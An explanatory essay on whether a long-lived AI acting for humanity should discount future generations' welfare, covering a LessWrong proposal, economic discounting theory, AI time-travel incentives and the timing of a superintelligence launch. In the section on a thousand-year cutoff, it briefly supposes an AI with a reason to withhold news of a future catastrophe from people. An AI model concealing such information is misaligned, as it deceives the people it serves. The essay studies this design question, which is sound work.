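# Should a long-lived AI acting for humanity discount the welfare of future generations exponentially?

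## What does it mean for an AI to discount future welfare, and where did the proposal come from?

Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the further in the future it is. Governments discount when they compare the cost of a flood wall this year with the damage it will prevent in forty years, and investors discount when they price a bond. Around 2010, a commenter on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, proposed that an AI acting for humanity over decades or centuries should discount human welfare in a similar way. At any given time, the AI would work mainly for the people alive then, and it would give future people's welfare a weight that shrinks by a constant percentage with each additional year.

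Welfare here means how well people's lives go, as distinct from the money or goods they have. The discount rate, δ, is approximately the percentage by which the weight on welfare falls with each year of distance in time, so that welfare t years ahead has the weight 1/(1+δ)^t. The discounting is exponential because every further year divides the weight by the same number, whether that year is the next one or the five-hundredth. The weights at a few rates are as follows.

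| Discount rate (δ) | 10 years ahead | 50 years ahead | 100 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.905 |
| 1% | 0.905 | 0.608 | 0.370 |
| 2% | 0.820 | 0.372 | 0.138 |
| 5% | 0.614 | 0.087 | 0.008 |

To turn weights into choices, an AI needs something to add up. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the economic literature, sets out the usual sum. A benevolent planner takes the total welfare W(t) of everyone alive at each time t, multiplies it by a weight Δ(t), and adds the results across time:

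V = Σ Δ(t) × W(t)

The planner then picks the course with the highest expected V. With exponential discounting, Δ(t) is 1/(1+δ)^t. A planner who does not discount sets Δ(t) to 1 throughout, so including the weight in the sum does not presuppose discounting. Economists invented this planner as a convenience, but an AI acting for all of humanity would come close to being one. However, as Greaves points out, the standard treatment takes the size of the population as given, and anyone who uses the sum to compare futures with different numbers of people is committed to total utilitarianism, the view that more welfare in total is always better, even when it comes from there being more people. Treating the population as fixed is a fair simplification for judging a motorway, but an AI at work for centuries would affect how many people there are.

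In the LessWrong debate, the proposal's author asked whether it is better to save 3 lives today or 4 lives in 50 years. If each life saved holds the same amount of welfare and the later rescue is certain to succeed, the two options are equal when 3 = 4/(1+δ)^50, which gives a discount rate δ of about 0.58% a year. An AI saves the four only if its rate is lower than this. The four future lives count as 3.8 present lives at 0.1%, 2.4 at 1%, and about a third of one life at 5%. At 5%, the AI would let eleven people die fifty years from now to save one person today.

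### Reasons for discounting

People discount for quite different reasons, and you can't tell from the arithmetic which reason someone has. Pure discounting gives later welfare less weight only because it is later. A pure discounter with a rate above 0.58% saves the three even when the later rescue is certain to succeed.

Instrumental discounting gives a later benefit less weight because it may not arrive, because nobody can foresee it, or because present action has little influence on it. Suppose a catastrophe that would make the later rescue impossible has a 0.5% chance of happening each year (its hazard rate). The chance of getting through fifty years without one is then about 78%, so the four lives come to 3.1 expected lives. A discount rate of 0.5% would reduce the number by about as much, but here each of the four people, if they exist, still counts as one.

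Consumption discounting applies to goods and money. Later people will probably be richer, and an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so a pound's worth of benefit to them weighs less. Their welfare may count in full all the same. Economists combine this effect with pure discounting in a formula named after Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician whose 1928 paper on saving many economists regard as the origin of the subject:

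r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on consumption, g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how fast the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. If η is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the welfare they get from an extra pound. If consumption grows by 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years, and an extra pound then does half as much good as one given now.

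Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, report almost universal agreement with Ramsey's account of saving, except for δ, the rate of pure time preference. Ramsey himself called this preference ethically indefensible, but he kept it in his formulas because people do have it and a theory of saving has to allow for it. Economists also argue about η, but over how much good a pound does or how much inequality between generations matters. Only δ bears on whether a later person's welfare counts for less. Since the LessWrong proposal is about welfare and not money, δ is the term that needs defending.

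Economists do not always include the same things in δ. Beard and Kaczmarek note that Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change used a δ of 0.1%, all of it for an assumed risk of human extinction. In this report's terms, that is instrumental discounting, and Stern's pure rate was zero. British government practice separates the two. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the UK Treasury, break the existing 3.5% rate for public projects into 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth and 1% for catastrophic risk. For health, the guidance they reviewed drops the growth term, on the argument that rising wealth has no bearing on health, which leaves 1.5%.

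In the choice between the three lives and the four, the pure rate of 0.5% alone makes the four future lives count as 3.1, so the planner saves them. With the catastrophe term added, they count as 1.9, so the planner saves the three. (The guidance uses lower rates beyond 30 years, which would raise the 1.9 a little.) The catastrophe term reverses the choice even though it has nothing to do with how much later people matter. Freeman and Groom recommend leaving the pure rate at 0.5%, though they grant that it is zero on some accounts of welfare and that there are few good estimates of what the public prefers.

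### The now pointer

The 2010 proposal amended an older idea about what a very powerful AI should aim at. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that such an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more, had thought longer and were more the people they wished to be. For example, if a man asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his extrapolated wish is for box B. "Coherent" means that the AI acts only on wishes on which many people's extrapolated wants strongly agree, without strong opposition from others.

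In August 2008 Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted an essay on moral disagreement. He remarked in the comments that a sound strategy for building an AI to act for humanity would have to turn out well even if Archimedes had used it. About two years later other readers took up the remark, and one doubted that extrapolating people's wishes would give the same result for everyone, given how much people favour themselves.

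A commenter with the username Perplexed replied that two people can share the same "source code" for their values and still want different things, because the code may contain parameters that each person fills in differently. One parameter is a "self pointer", which refers to the person who holds the values, and another is a "now pointer", which refers to that person's own time, antiquity for Archimedes and about 2010 for Yudkowsky. The pointers work like the words "I" and "now", which have the same meaning for everyone but refer to different people and times. On this view, both men may care more about the present and near future than about the distant future, but the present and near future are different periods for each of them.

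An AI that acts for everybody has to combine these values somehow. Perplexed was content to give each person's values equal weight for the self pointers, but thought it would be a mistake to do the same with the now pointers. Perplexed gave little argument for this in the comment, but was presumably worried that an AI in 2100 would have to give as much weight to what people in 2010 wanted for 2010, or to what people in 2300 will want for 2300, as to the wishes of the people around it.

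Perplexed wanted a weighting that changes over time, "a system of exponential discounting". An AI acting in 2100 should mostly satisfy the desires of people alive in 2100. It should give some consideration to 2110, because people in 2100 will take some interest in that year, and less to 2200, because they will take little interest in it and leave it to people living nearer to that time.

The comment doesn't specify a discount rate, and its wording is compatible with very different ones. At 1% a year, welfare in 2110 counts nine-tenths as much as welfare in 2100, and welfare in 2200 still counts more than a third as much, which fits poorly with an AI that works mostly for the people of 2100. At 5%, welfare in 2200 counts less than a hundredth as much. Perplexed also noted that people differ in how steeply they discount and in how many descendants or copies of themselves they want, and did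 not know whether CEV would need separate rules for merging those differences.

Another participant objected that designers should not build a discount rate into an AI at all, since a capable machine could work out for itself how far ahead it should look. Perplexed answered that building one in had never been the intention and admitted not having made that clear. Perplexed wanted the AI to have a single basic instruction, to construct its values by studying people, along the lines of CEV. It would then acquire a discount rate because the people it studied have one. The rate could change as lifespans change, as people are born and die, or as some people move their minds onto computers and choose to run them at different speeds. Perplexed objected just as firmly to building in a rate of zero.

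In the exchange, Perplexed also distinguished between pure and instrumental discounting. Human impatience may have evolved for practical reasons, for instance because an animal that waits may die before its reward comes. But a person born with that impatience need not hold it for those reasons, just as parents don't love their children in order to spread genes. So a preference that evolved for instrumental reasons can be a pure preference in the person who has it, and an AI that took its values from people would also take on that preference.

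This clarification makes the proposal more plausible but somewhat less neat. At any one date the AI can still discount exponentially, at whatever rate it has learned from people by then. But that rate may differ between 2100 and 2150, so the proposal no longer uses the single constant δ of the first comment.

### Whose discounting is it?

Neither version distinguishes between two things an AI might do. It might itself discount later welfare, adding up the welfare of everyone present and future with weights like those in the table. Or it might serve living people who discount later welfare, in which case people not yet born matter only as far as the living care about them.

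Suppose that in 2100 the AI has to decide whether to seal a waste store that will otherwise leak in 2200 and injure 1,000 people. An AI that itself discounts at 1% a year treats this as equal to 370 injuries in 2100, whatever anyone alive in 2100 thinks. An AI that serves the living has to find out how much they care about people in 2200. The leak counts for nothing if they don't care at all, and as 1,000 injuries if they care as much as they do about themselves. A careless designer could also build an AI that applies its own 1% discount on top of a 1% discount by the living. The leak would then count as 137 injuries, about the same as under a 2% rate that nobody chose.

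The wording of the original comment mostly suggests an AI that serves the people alive at the time. In 2100 it satisfies the desires of people then living, and it looks ahead to 2110 because those people will. But the phrase "weighting scheme" suggests an AI with weights of its own, and so does the question about saving three lives or four, which has a definite answer once δ is known. In the clarification, the AI learns its discount rate from people and then adopts it as its own, which does little to settle whether it is serving their desires or applying its own weights.

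The two designs need different defences. Greaves separates the question of which outcomes are better from the question of what a given agent ought to do. An AI that itself discounts, using the sum V, treats an outcome as worse when the same welfare comes later, so defending it requires showing that such an outcome is worse. Defending an AI that serves the living doesn't require this, because someone can believe that a life in 2200 is worth exactly as much as a life in 2100 and still hold that an AI should answer only to people who exist.

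Economists have a parallel disagreement about δ. Beard and Kaczmarek describe a "positivist" approach, which holds that a social discount rate must reflect people's actual time preference, whether or not it is ethically defensible. They contrast this with a "normativist" approach, which holds that there are good moral reasons for the preference. An AI that serves the living resembles the positivist economist, though not exactly, because CEV starts from what people would want after learning and reflection, which might remove their impatience.

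Beard and Kaczmarek, who take the normativist side, point out that a parent may give special care to their own child without believing that the child's welfare is worth more than a stranger's. Similarly, they argue, people may have reason to care less about distant generations even though welfare in the far future is no less valuable in itself. Some of the reasons they survey rest on ties between particular people, such as kinship with the next generation. An AI has no children in the next generation, so if it has a reason of that kind at all, it has it on behalf of the people it serves. Kinship is therefore an argument for the design that serves the living, but not yet for the one that discounts on its own account.

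### From which date does the AI count?

The formula 1/(1+δ)^t needs a starting point for t. An AI with a rolling evaluation date measures t from the moment of each decision, while an AI with a fixed evaluation date always measures it from the same date, such as the day of its launch.

Suppose an AI launched in 2030 discounts welfare at 2% a year. If it discounts from a rolling date, which is always the present, then in 2100 it gives welfare in that year a weight of 1 and welfare in 2110 a weight of 0.82. If the date is fixed at 2030, those weights are 0.25 and 0.205.

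Perplexed had the rolling version in mind, since the now pointer moves along with the people who have it. Later in the debate, Perplexed stated the principle that a life one year ahead has the same value to someone judging today as a life one year ahead will have to someone judging a century from now. That principle holds in the rolling version but not with a date fixed at launch, where a discount rate of 2% a year would make the second life count for about a seventh of the first.

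Discounting from a fixed date is much less harsh on the people of 2100 than it looks. Under either scheme, welfare in 2110 gets 0.82 times the weight of welfare in 2100. An AI choosing in 2100 between a benefit that year and one ten years later compares only this ratio, so it makes the same choice. The fixed date does harm when the AI compares discounted welfare with something that does not shrink. For example, its designers might tell it to intervene in human affairs only when the gain in welfare, discounted from the launch date, exceeds a set amount. By 2100 a gain would have to be four times as large as at launch to qualify, so the AI would have grown steadily more passive only because time had passed.

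For the schemes to agree, the rate must also be the same at every distance in time. Freeman and Groom recommend a rate for ordinary public projects that starts at 3%, falls to 2.5% after 30 years and falls again after 75. Those rates are for money, but a designer could give an AI a declining schedule for welfare too. In 2100, an AI that applied this schedule from a fixed date of 2030 would discount the coming year at 2.5%, while one that used a rolling date would discount it at 3%.

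## How far ahead would a discounting AI care?

An AI that discounts at a constant rate cares at least a little about every future year, because an exponential weight never reaches zero. The weight falls moderately over a few decades but enormously over centuries. The table gives the number of future people whose combined welfare counts as much as one person's today.

| Discount rate (δ) | 100 years ahead | 500 years ahead | 1,000 years ahead |
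|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 145 | 21,000 |
| 2% | 7.2 | 20,000 | 400 million |
| 5% | 132 | 39 billion | 1.5 × 10^21 |

Yudkowsky published similar figures in a 2008 essay against discounting. He calculated that, at 5% a year, one person tortured today outweighs 168 people tortured a century from now, or a googol people (1 followed by a hundred zeros) tortured 4,490 years from now. His 168 is higher than the 132 in the table because he multiplies by 0.95 for each year instead of dividing by 1.05, which is equivalent to a rate of about 5.3%.

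He meant the figures as a moral objection, but they also describe how a discounting AI would act. At a 5% discount rate, it would let eight billion people die 468 years from now to save one person today. At 1%, it would make that choice only if the deaths were about 2,300 years away, and at 0.1%, only if they were nearly 23,000 years away.

### A cut-off after a thousand years

Yudkowsky also described people who hoped to build general AI but could not make their mathematics work over an infinite future, so they proposed that the AI plan only a thousand years ahead. He objected that such an AI would accept making the galaxy explode, as long as the explosion came at least 1,001 years later.

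One commenter thought this exaggerated the danger, because people alive in year 1,000 would not want to live in a galaxy that is going to explode in year 1,001. An AI that gives people what they want would therefore prevent the explosion, even though it does not count welfare after year 1,000.

This works if the AI aims at what people want, but not if it adds up how well their lives go, because people who never hear about the explosion can live happily until the end. The AI would then have a reason not to tell them. Even in the first case, the AI protects the future only as far ahead as the last people it counts care about. They would probably object to a disaster in their grandchildren's time, but perhaps not much to one in year 3,000.

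Exponential discounting has no sudden cutoff of this kind, but a high rate has nearly the same effect in practice. At 5% a year, a disaster that kills a trillion people in a thousand years counts for less than a billionth as much as one death today. The AI would prevent the disaster only if doing so required almost no sacrifice now.

### Time travel

The formula 1/(1+δ)^t also gives the past, where t is negative, a weight greater than 1. At Yudkowsky's 5% rate, one person alive in the year 1600 outweighs 1.2 billion people alive in 2008. He asked his readers whether they would burn that many people alive to save the philosopher Giordano Bruno, who died at the stake in Rome in 1600. Carl Shulman, who works on the risks of advanced AI, had pointed out to him that an AI with a 5% rate would have a nearly infinite incentive to spend everything it has on attempting time travel, for example by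 hunting for a wormhole with one end in the past.

A commenter replied that the AI probably wouldn't search if it knew how hopeless that was, or if it had anything useful to do. A discounting AI would value present time too highly to spend it on a hopeless search.

That answer works for ordinary long shots, but the possible gain here is too large for it. A reader commenting on another LessWrong post, *Rationalists don’t care about the future*, assumed much gentler discounting, with weights that halve every thousand years. Even then, sending one person back to the beginning of the universe for a year would be worth more than 10^4,154,213 years of life today. To ignore the search, the AI would have to put the chance of success below 1 in 10^4,154,213, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify so much confidence.

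The weak point of Shulman's argument is that it gives weight to people who lived before the evaluation date, while the LessWrong proposal gives them none. If the AI's sum starts at the present, a rescue in 1600 adds nothing to it. If the sum starts at a launch date in 2030, an AI in 2100 would gain something by going back in time, but even at 5% a life in 2030 counts only 30 times as much as one in 2100. That gain would not justify a hopeless search for a way to do so. A designer can therefore keep exponential discounting and avoid the problem, but must specify when the sum begins.

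### Growth against discounting

Population growth counteracts the discount. If the population grows by a proportion n each year and average welfare stays the same, the combined weight of everyone alive is multiplied by (1+n)/(1+δ) each year, so it rises whenever n is larger than the discount rate δ.

Suppose the population grows by 2% a year and the AI discounts welfare at 1% a year. After 500 years each person counts for 1/145 of a person today, but there are about 20,000 times as many of them, so together they outweigh the present population by 138 to one. This AI cares mostly about the distant future even though it discounts. If the population instead grows by 1% and the AI discounts at 2%, the combined weight of everyone alive in a given year halves about every seventy years.

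A population can't grow by 2% a year forever. Nothing travels faster than light, so a civilisation that spreads through space for t years can occupy at most a sphere t light years in radius. The volume of that sphere grows with the cube of t. If a given volume can hold only so much welfare, total welfare eventually grows no faster than the cube of t.

A cube's percentage growth slows over time. It is about 3/t a year, which is 5% in year 60, 1% in year 300 and 0.1% in year 3,000. Discounting takes off the same percentage every year, so it always exceeds this growth eventually. The discounted total is proportional to t³e^(-δt), where e^(-δt) is the continuous version of the usual weight. It peaks after 3/δ years, which is 300 years at a 1% discount rate and 60 years at 5%. The next table shows how many years it takes to accumulate half of all the weight there will ever be, and how many to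 accumulate 99%.

| Discount rate (δ) | Half, steady population | 99%, steady population | Half, expansion at light speed | 99%, expansion at light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 690 | 4,600 | 3,700 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 69 | 460 | 370 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 35 | 230 | 180 | 500 |
| 5% | 14 | 92 | 73 | 200 |

*Rationalists don't care about the future* makes a similar calculation. In its model, the galaxy is a flat disc of 100 billion stars, and colonists spread from the centre at the speed of light. Welfare is proportional to the number of stars they hold, which at first grows roughly with the square of time. The weight on future welfare halves every ten years, a discount rate of about 7%, because investments roughly double in that time. According to the post, welfare after the first ten years then makes up only 3.3% of the total. The post therefore draws a more drastic conclusion, that a rational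 AI need not consider leaving Earth and that it would scarcely matter if all life eventually died out because it had stayed on one planet.

A commenter called Dreaded_Anomaly redid the calculation and found almost the opposite, with 97% of the total coming after year ten. The commenter is right, because the discounted total is about 720,000 units and the first ten years contribute 24,000 of them. The post's author disputed the commenter's result and then declined to track down the discrepancy.

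The post's argument still holds after the correction, but in a weaker form. In its model, the discounted value peaks after 29 years, and 99% of the weight falls within about 120 years. Less than one part in 10^26 falls after the first thousand years, by which time the colonists have covered only a fiftieth of the distance to the galaxy's edge. An AI with this discount rate would care about the next few generations and hardly at all about filling the galaxy. It would work hard to prevent an extinction in the coming decades but would be almost indifferent to one several centuries away.

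The 7% is also a return on money, which is the wrong rate to apply to welfare. As several commenters objected, people who don't discount welfare at all would still consider market returns when investing. The choice of rate matters even more with slower ships. A ship travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light needs more than four centuries to reach the nearest star. Welfare at that point counts for less than a trillionth as much as welfare today if discounted at 7% a year, but about two-thirds as much at 0.1%.

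*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on why we see no alien civilisations, suggests that high discount rates may prevent projects of this length, so that only civilisations with low rates act on the largest scales. Similarly, if several AIs had different discount rates, those that discounted least would presumably have the most influence on the far future.

All this assumes that the limit on growth is real. Shulman suggested that some loophole in physics might permit exponential expansion through space, into additional universes or to smaller scales. Another commenter asked how anyone could be even 99% sure that faster-than-light travel is impossible. If there is a 1% chance that the population can grow by 2% a year without end, and the AI discounts at 1%, then after about 470 years the expected discounted weight of the people alive at that time exceeds that of the present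 population, and it keeps rising. The sum over all future years is then infinite, a problem more often associated with AIs that don't discount. So a designer who wants an AI to concentrate on the next century or two can't rely on a 1% discount rate.

### Comparisons that come out the same at any rate

Sometimes the AI can rank two projects without knowing the discount rate. Foster and Mitra (2003), writing about investment, ask when one project has a higher present value than another at all discount rates. The obvious case is a project that costs less and returns more in every period, but they find that many other pairs of projects qualify.

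We can settle some of these by comparing running totals of what each option has delivered. If one option is sometimes ahead and never behind, it is better at every positive discount rate, because discounting favours whatever comes sooner. Saving three lives in year 10 therefore beats saving two in year 50 at any such rate. The comparison doesn't settle the choice between saving three lives today and four in fifty years, because the first option leads until year 50 and the second leads from then on.

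The philosopher Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* represents humanity's future as a curve showing its value at each moment. The value of changing the future is the area between the old curve and the new one. Discounting scales both curves down by the same proportion at any given date, so if two changes each raise the whole curve by a fixed percentage, the one with the larger percentage is worth more whatever the discount rate.

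Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving an immediate danger, and let V be the discounted value of the future if it does survive. An AI can raise the chance to 91%, or it can make life 1% better at every date after the danger. The first option is worth 0.01V and the second 0.009V. As long as V is positive and finite, the AI should choose the first whether it discounts at 0.1% or 5%, because the rate changes V but not which option is worth more.

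The discount rate matters again when a change affects the timing of benefits. Suppose welfare will rise far above its present level, and the AI can bring the whole future forward by one year. That is worth roughly δV, where δ is the annual discount rate and V is the total discounted welfare of the future. A 1% improvement in welfare at every date is worth 0.01V, so the AI would prefer to bring the future forward if it discounts at 2%, but would prefer the 1% improvement if it discounts at 0.5%.

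### When to launch a superintelligence

An advanced AI could bring large benefits forward and could also end the human future, so the best time to launch one may depend heavily on the rate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models this choice from the standpoint of people now alive. They have 40 years left to live on average. If the launch succeeds, they can expect about 1,400, because death rates stay at those of healthy 20-year-olds, and if it fails everyone dies. Safety work lowers the risk of failure by a constant percentage each year, but people go on dying during the wait. The best number of years to wait is

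t* = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + δ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). A result of zero or less means waiting doesn't help. The discount rate δ is in the numerator, so a higher discount rate means a later launch. Bostrom's results for an initial risk of 50% are as follows.

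| Yearly reduction in risk | No discounting | δ = 1.5% | δ = 3% | δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | 3.0 years | 29.1 years | 55.7 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 4.0 years |

Impatient people should wait longer to launch a superintelligence, because most of the gain is far in the future. At a 3% discount rate, the 1,400 years they expect if the launch succeeds are worth only 33, and the 40 years they expect without a superintelligence are worth 18. If safety work achieves nothing, a 50% chance of 33 years is worth less than 18 for certain, so they should never launch. Without discounting, a 50% chance of 1,400 years is far better than 40, so they should launch at once. When safety improves quickly, the rate hardly matters, because a few years of waiting remove most of the risk.

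Bostrom also finds that discounting can instead shorten the best wait before launch if life afterwards is better as well as longer, because impatient people want the improvement sooner. If life becomes twice as good, the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the best wait falls from 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5% to 5.7 years at 5%. But if the initial risk is 80% and safety work removes only 1% of it each year, the same increase in the discount rate still lengthens the best wait, from 21.9 years to 31.4.

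The δ in this model applies to later years in the lives of people who already exist, so the model fits an AI that serves living people, if they care only about themselves. Bostrom leaves the welfare of possible future generations for other work, but notes that the danger of extinction becomes a central concern once they count. At a discount rate near zero, future generations would dominate the choice and could justify very long waits, while at 5%, people born more than a century from now would hardly affect it.

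*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a planner who compares total welfare with and without transformative AI, weighing faster growth against the risk of extinction. It allows the discount rate to reflect several motives, including short-sightedness and the fear of human extinction. A planner who used such a rate in a model that already includes a probability of extinction would count the same danger twice. Bostrom avoids this by modelling deaths separately and using δ only for pure time preference.

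## Do later lives count for less?

Most moral philosophers who have written about pure discounting reject it. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that, from what he called a universal point of view, "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". He accepted only instrumental discounting, which allows for our greater uncertainty about how our acts will affect later people and whether those people will exist. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020) quote the full passage, including this exception, in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*. Ramsey blamed pure discounting on a weak imagination. John Rawls, the best-known critic of utilitarianism in the twentieth century, found no grounds for it either, so utilitarians are not alone in rejecting it.

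The basic argument against discounting future welfare is that being born later does not make anyone less deserving or their hunger less pressing. Chichilnisky and her co-authors compare two lives that are identical except that one starts today and the other in 35 years. At a discount rate of 2% a year, the later life counts half as much, which they describe as discriminating by date of birth.

Yudkowsky compared discounting later lives to racial discrimination. He could not see why clean water for a poor family in 2008 should be 5% more important than clean water for a similar family in 2009. He suspected that discounting seems acceptable only because the people who do it are alive now and give themselves the most weight. They would like it less, he thought, if people from the past were still alive and counted for more.

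The comparison with racism works well against anyone who thinks later welfare is simply worth less, but less well against someone who favours people near in time as a mother favours her own children, since few people would compare her to a racist. So we need to know whether closeness in time is more like sharing a race or more like being related.

### Distance in time and distance in space

Critics of discounting often compare time with space. Suppose an official proposed counting a death 1% less for every hundred miles between the victim and the capital. A death 5,000 miles away would then count about 0.61 as much as one in the capital, the same weight that a 1% annual discount rate gives a death fifty years from now. Hardly anyone would accept the rule about distance, and these critics see no better reason to accept the one about time.

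One answer is to discount for distance in both space and time. Despite his famous remark against discounting, Ramsey once wrote that he drew his picture of the world in perspective, with people in the foreground and the stars very small, and that he did the same with time. He thought the cooling of the world was so far off that, at compound discount, its present value was almost nothing. Beard and Kaczmarek cite this as a sign that Ramsey's own views were less strict than his economics. But he was describing what mattered to him, and an official who budgeted this way would neglect people in distant regions.

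A better answer is that time differs from space in ways that matter morally. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that we can affect the future but not the past, and that resources tend to grow over time. Later generations will therefore probably be better off than we are, and they can't send wealth back to us. They conclude that a planner who cares about equality should give later welfare less weight, and that this lower weight belongs in δ rather than in η, where economists usually put it.

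The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued against this kind of reasoning, saying that some later people will be badly off and that it is wrong to discount their welfare because they have rich contemporaries. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that those rich contemporaries are the ones who should help. Providing for the poor of today would have been a heavy burden for the Victorian rich, while a modern billionaire could do it and still be very rich.

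That is a fair point about who should pay, but it depends on how wealthy people are, not when they live. If an AI can predict that a certain group in 2200 will be poor and get no help, the argument gives it no reason to discount their welfare. If climate change makes most people in 2200 poorer than people today, the same concern for equality would be a reason to give their welfare more weight.

Later people's claims can also be stronger because influence runs only forwards in time. When a flood hits a distant country, its neighbours can help. But if a decision made in 2100 will poison a river in 2200, only people alive in or before 2100 can stop that decision.

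### Does impartiality demand too much?

Economists have a different worry, that without discounting, people alive today would have to give up nearly everything. Chichilnisky and her co-authors trace this worry to two arguments that the economist Kenneth Arrow took from his colleague Tjalling Koopmans. One, about whether anybody can rank infinite futures without discounting, is more a logical problem than an ethical one. The other is that a planner who does not discount would impose excessive sacrifices on earlier generations. Saving a pound today reduces this generation's welfare by a finite amount, but if the benefits last forever, infinitely many later generations each gain something, however small. So it seems people should save more, however much they already save.

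Ramsey's formula, r = δ + ηg, shows how much more. Suppose all income comes from capital, which always earns a return r. If people save a share s of their income, their income and consumption grow at the rate g = s × r. Substituting this into the formula gives the best saving rate:

s = (r − δ) / (ηr)

Without discounting, δ is zero and the best saving rate is 1/η, whatever the return on capital. Arrow calculated that people should then save at least two-thirds of their income, the rate when η is 1.5, and called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain". The table shows the best saving rates when capital earns 5%.

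| η | No discounting | δ = 1% | δ = 2% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 53% | 40% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 27% | 20% | 13% |

Discounting reduces the sacrifice, but so does a higher η, which means that the benefit of extra money falls faster as people get richer. Raising η from 1.5 to 3 halves the saving rate to 33%, as would a discount rate of 2.5%. An AI that used the higher η would still count everyone's welfare equally.

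A high η has awkward consequences of its own. Beard and Kaczmarek recount how Stern and a co-author raised one of them with the climate economist William Nordhaus. If η is 3, a pound does 125 times as much good for someone with a fifth of a rich person's resources as for the rich person, so it is worth taking money from the rich to give to the poor even if 99% of it is lost on the way. An AI that used this η to spare the present generation would also have to redistribute a great deal within that generation.

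However, Arrow's two-thirds figure also depends on capital always earning the same return. In most economic models, each extra machine adds less output than the one before. Suppose a third of income goes to the owners of capital, 5% of capital wears out each year, technology raises consumption by 2% a year and η is 1.5. The best long-run saving rate is then about 29% of income without discounting, compared with 23% at a discount rate of 2%. Saving the extra six percentage points would be a real sacrifice, but not an unacceptable strain.

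Even if the sacrifice were extreme, exponential discounting would be a strange way to limit it. Arrow appealed to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that people may give extra weight to their own interests. This might allow people alive in 2100 to count their own welfare ten times as much as anyone else's, but it gives them no reason to care less about 2300 than about 2200, since they will be dead by 2200. Yet at a discount rate of 1% a year, welfare in 2200 counts 2.7 times as much as welfare in 2300.

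An AI in charge would impose the sacrifice on the living, which is a good reason to limit how much it may take from them. Within such a limit, the AI could count later welfare in full and still prevent a disaster in 2300 whenever that required little sacrifice. An AI in 2100 that discounted at 5% a year would treat 17,000 deaths in 2300 as equal to one in its own time, even if preventing them required no large sacrifice from anyone.

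### Family and special obligations

The argument from family ties avoids this problem because it gives people a reason to distinguish between one later generation and another. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen starts from the common view that parents may, and to some extent must, favour their own children. They may also favour their grandchildren, though less, and their great-grandchildren less still. The next generation consists of our children, nieces and nephews, and each generation after it is more distantly related to us. So we may give each generation's welfare less weight than that of the one before.

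Parfit had already objected to this idea because he thought special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm. His examples in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* include deaths from escaped radiation, a case much like the leaking waste store in 2200. Mogensen replies that relationships do matter to harm, since it seems far worse to turn a runaway trolley towards your own child than towards a stranger. He adds that a large policy affects who meets whom, and therefore who is born. After a few centuries everyone alive may owe their existence to the policy, so on some accounts of harm it cannot have harmed them.

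The trolley case doesn't help with the waste store, though. It shows that we have an extra reason not to kill our relatives, but it doesn't show that we have less reason than usual to avoid killing strangers. A parent may buy a toy for their own child instead of medicine for someone else's, but may not poison a well to pay for the toy.

Parfit's other objection was that family ties can't justify a constant discount rate. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everyone, and only that addition fades over the generations. A remote descendant should therefore never count for less than a stranger alive today, but with a constant rate they eventually will. Mogensen agrees, and calculates that at 1.5% a year, one person today counts as much as 1,710 people in 500 years. Accepting that weighting would also mean valuing one of our own people above 1,710 living strangers, which he considers excessive clan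 loyalty. He suggests that, leaving aside the risk of extinction, the weight given to future people should probably never fall below 1/500.

Suppose this floor of 1/500 is the weight we owe to strangers, and the rest comes from kinship and halves every thirty years. The total weight then falls by about 2.3% a year at first, by 0.8% a year after three centuries, and hardly at all after five centuries. If a steady population lasts a million years, the floor adds up to 2,000 years of welfare at today's value, and the kinship part adds up to 43 years. Mogensen accepts that his view may still require great sacrifices for the distant future.

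Another objection is that a Norwegian's ties to her great-grandchildren give her no reason to prefer a Bangladeshi alive today to one born in 2150, because both are strangers to her. Mogensen answers that some decisions are for everyone now alive to make together. He imagines that Hiroko's child, Nadezhda's child and Zoya, whom neither woman knows, are all drowning, and that the two women can together save exactly two of them. Neither woman has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to Zoya, but together they have most reason to save their two children. Similarly, all the people now alive may together have most reason to favour the next generation, since all of its members are somebody's children.

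The example makes it plausible that a group can have such reasons, but it doesn't show that they fade over time. If we measure kinship by shared genes, a child is related by a half to each of its two parents, by a quarter to each of its four grandparents, and by an eighth to each of its eight great-grandparents, so the total is one in each generation. This doesn't refute Mogensen, because he does not define kinship by genes and doubts that a group simply inherits its members' reasons. But he leaves open how a group's reasons do arise from those of its members, and without an answer we can't tell whether its concern should decline, or how quickly.

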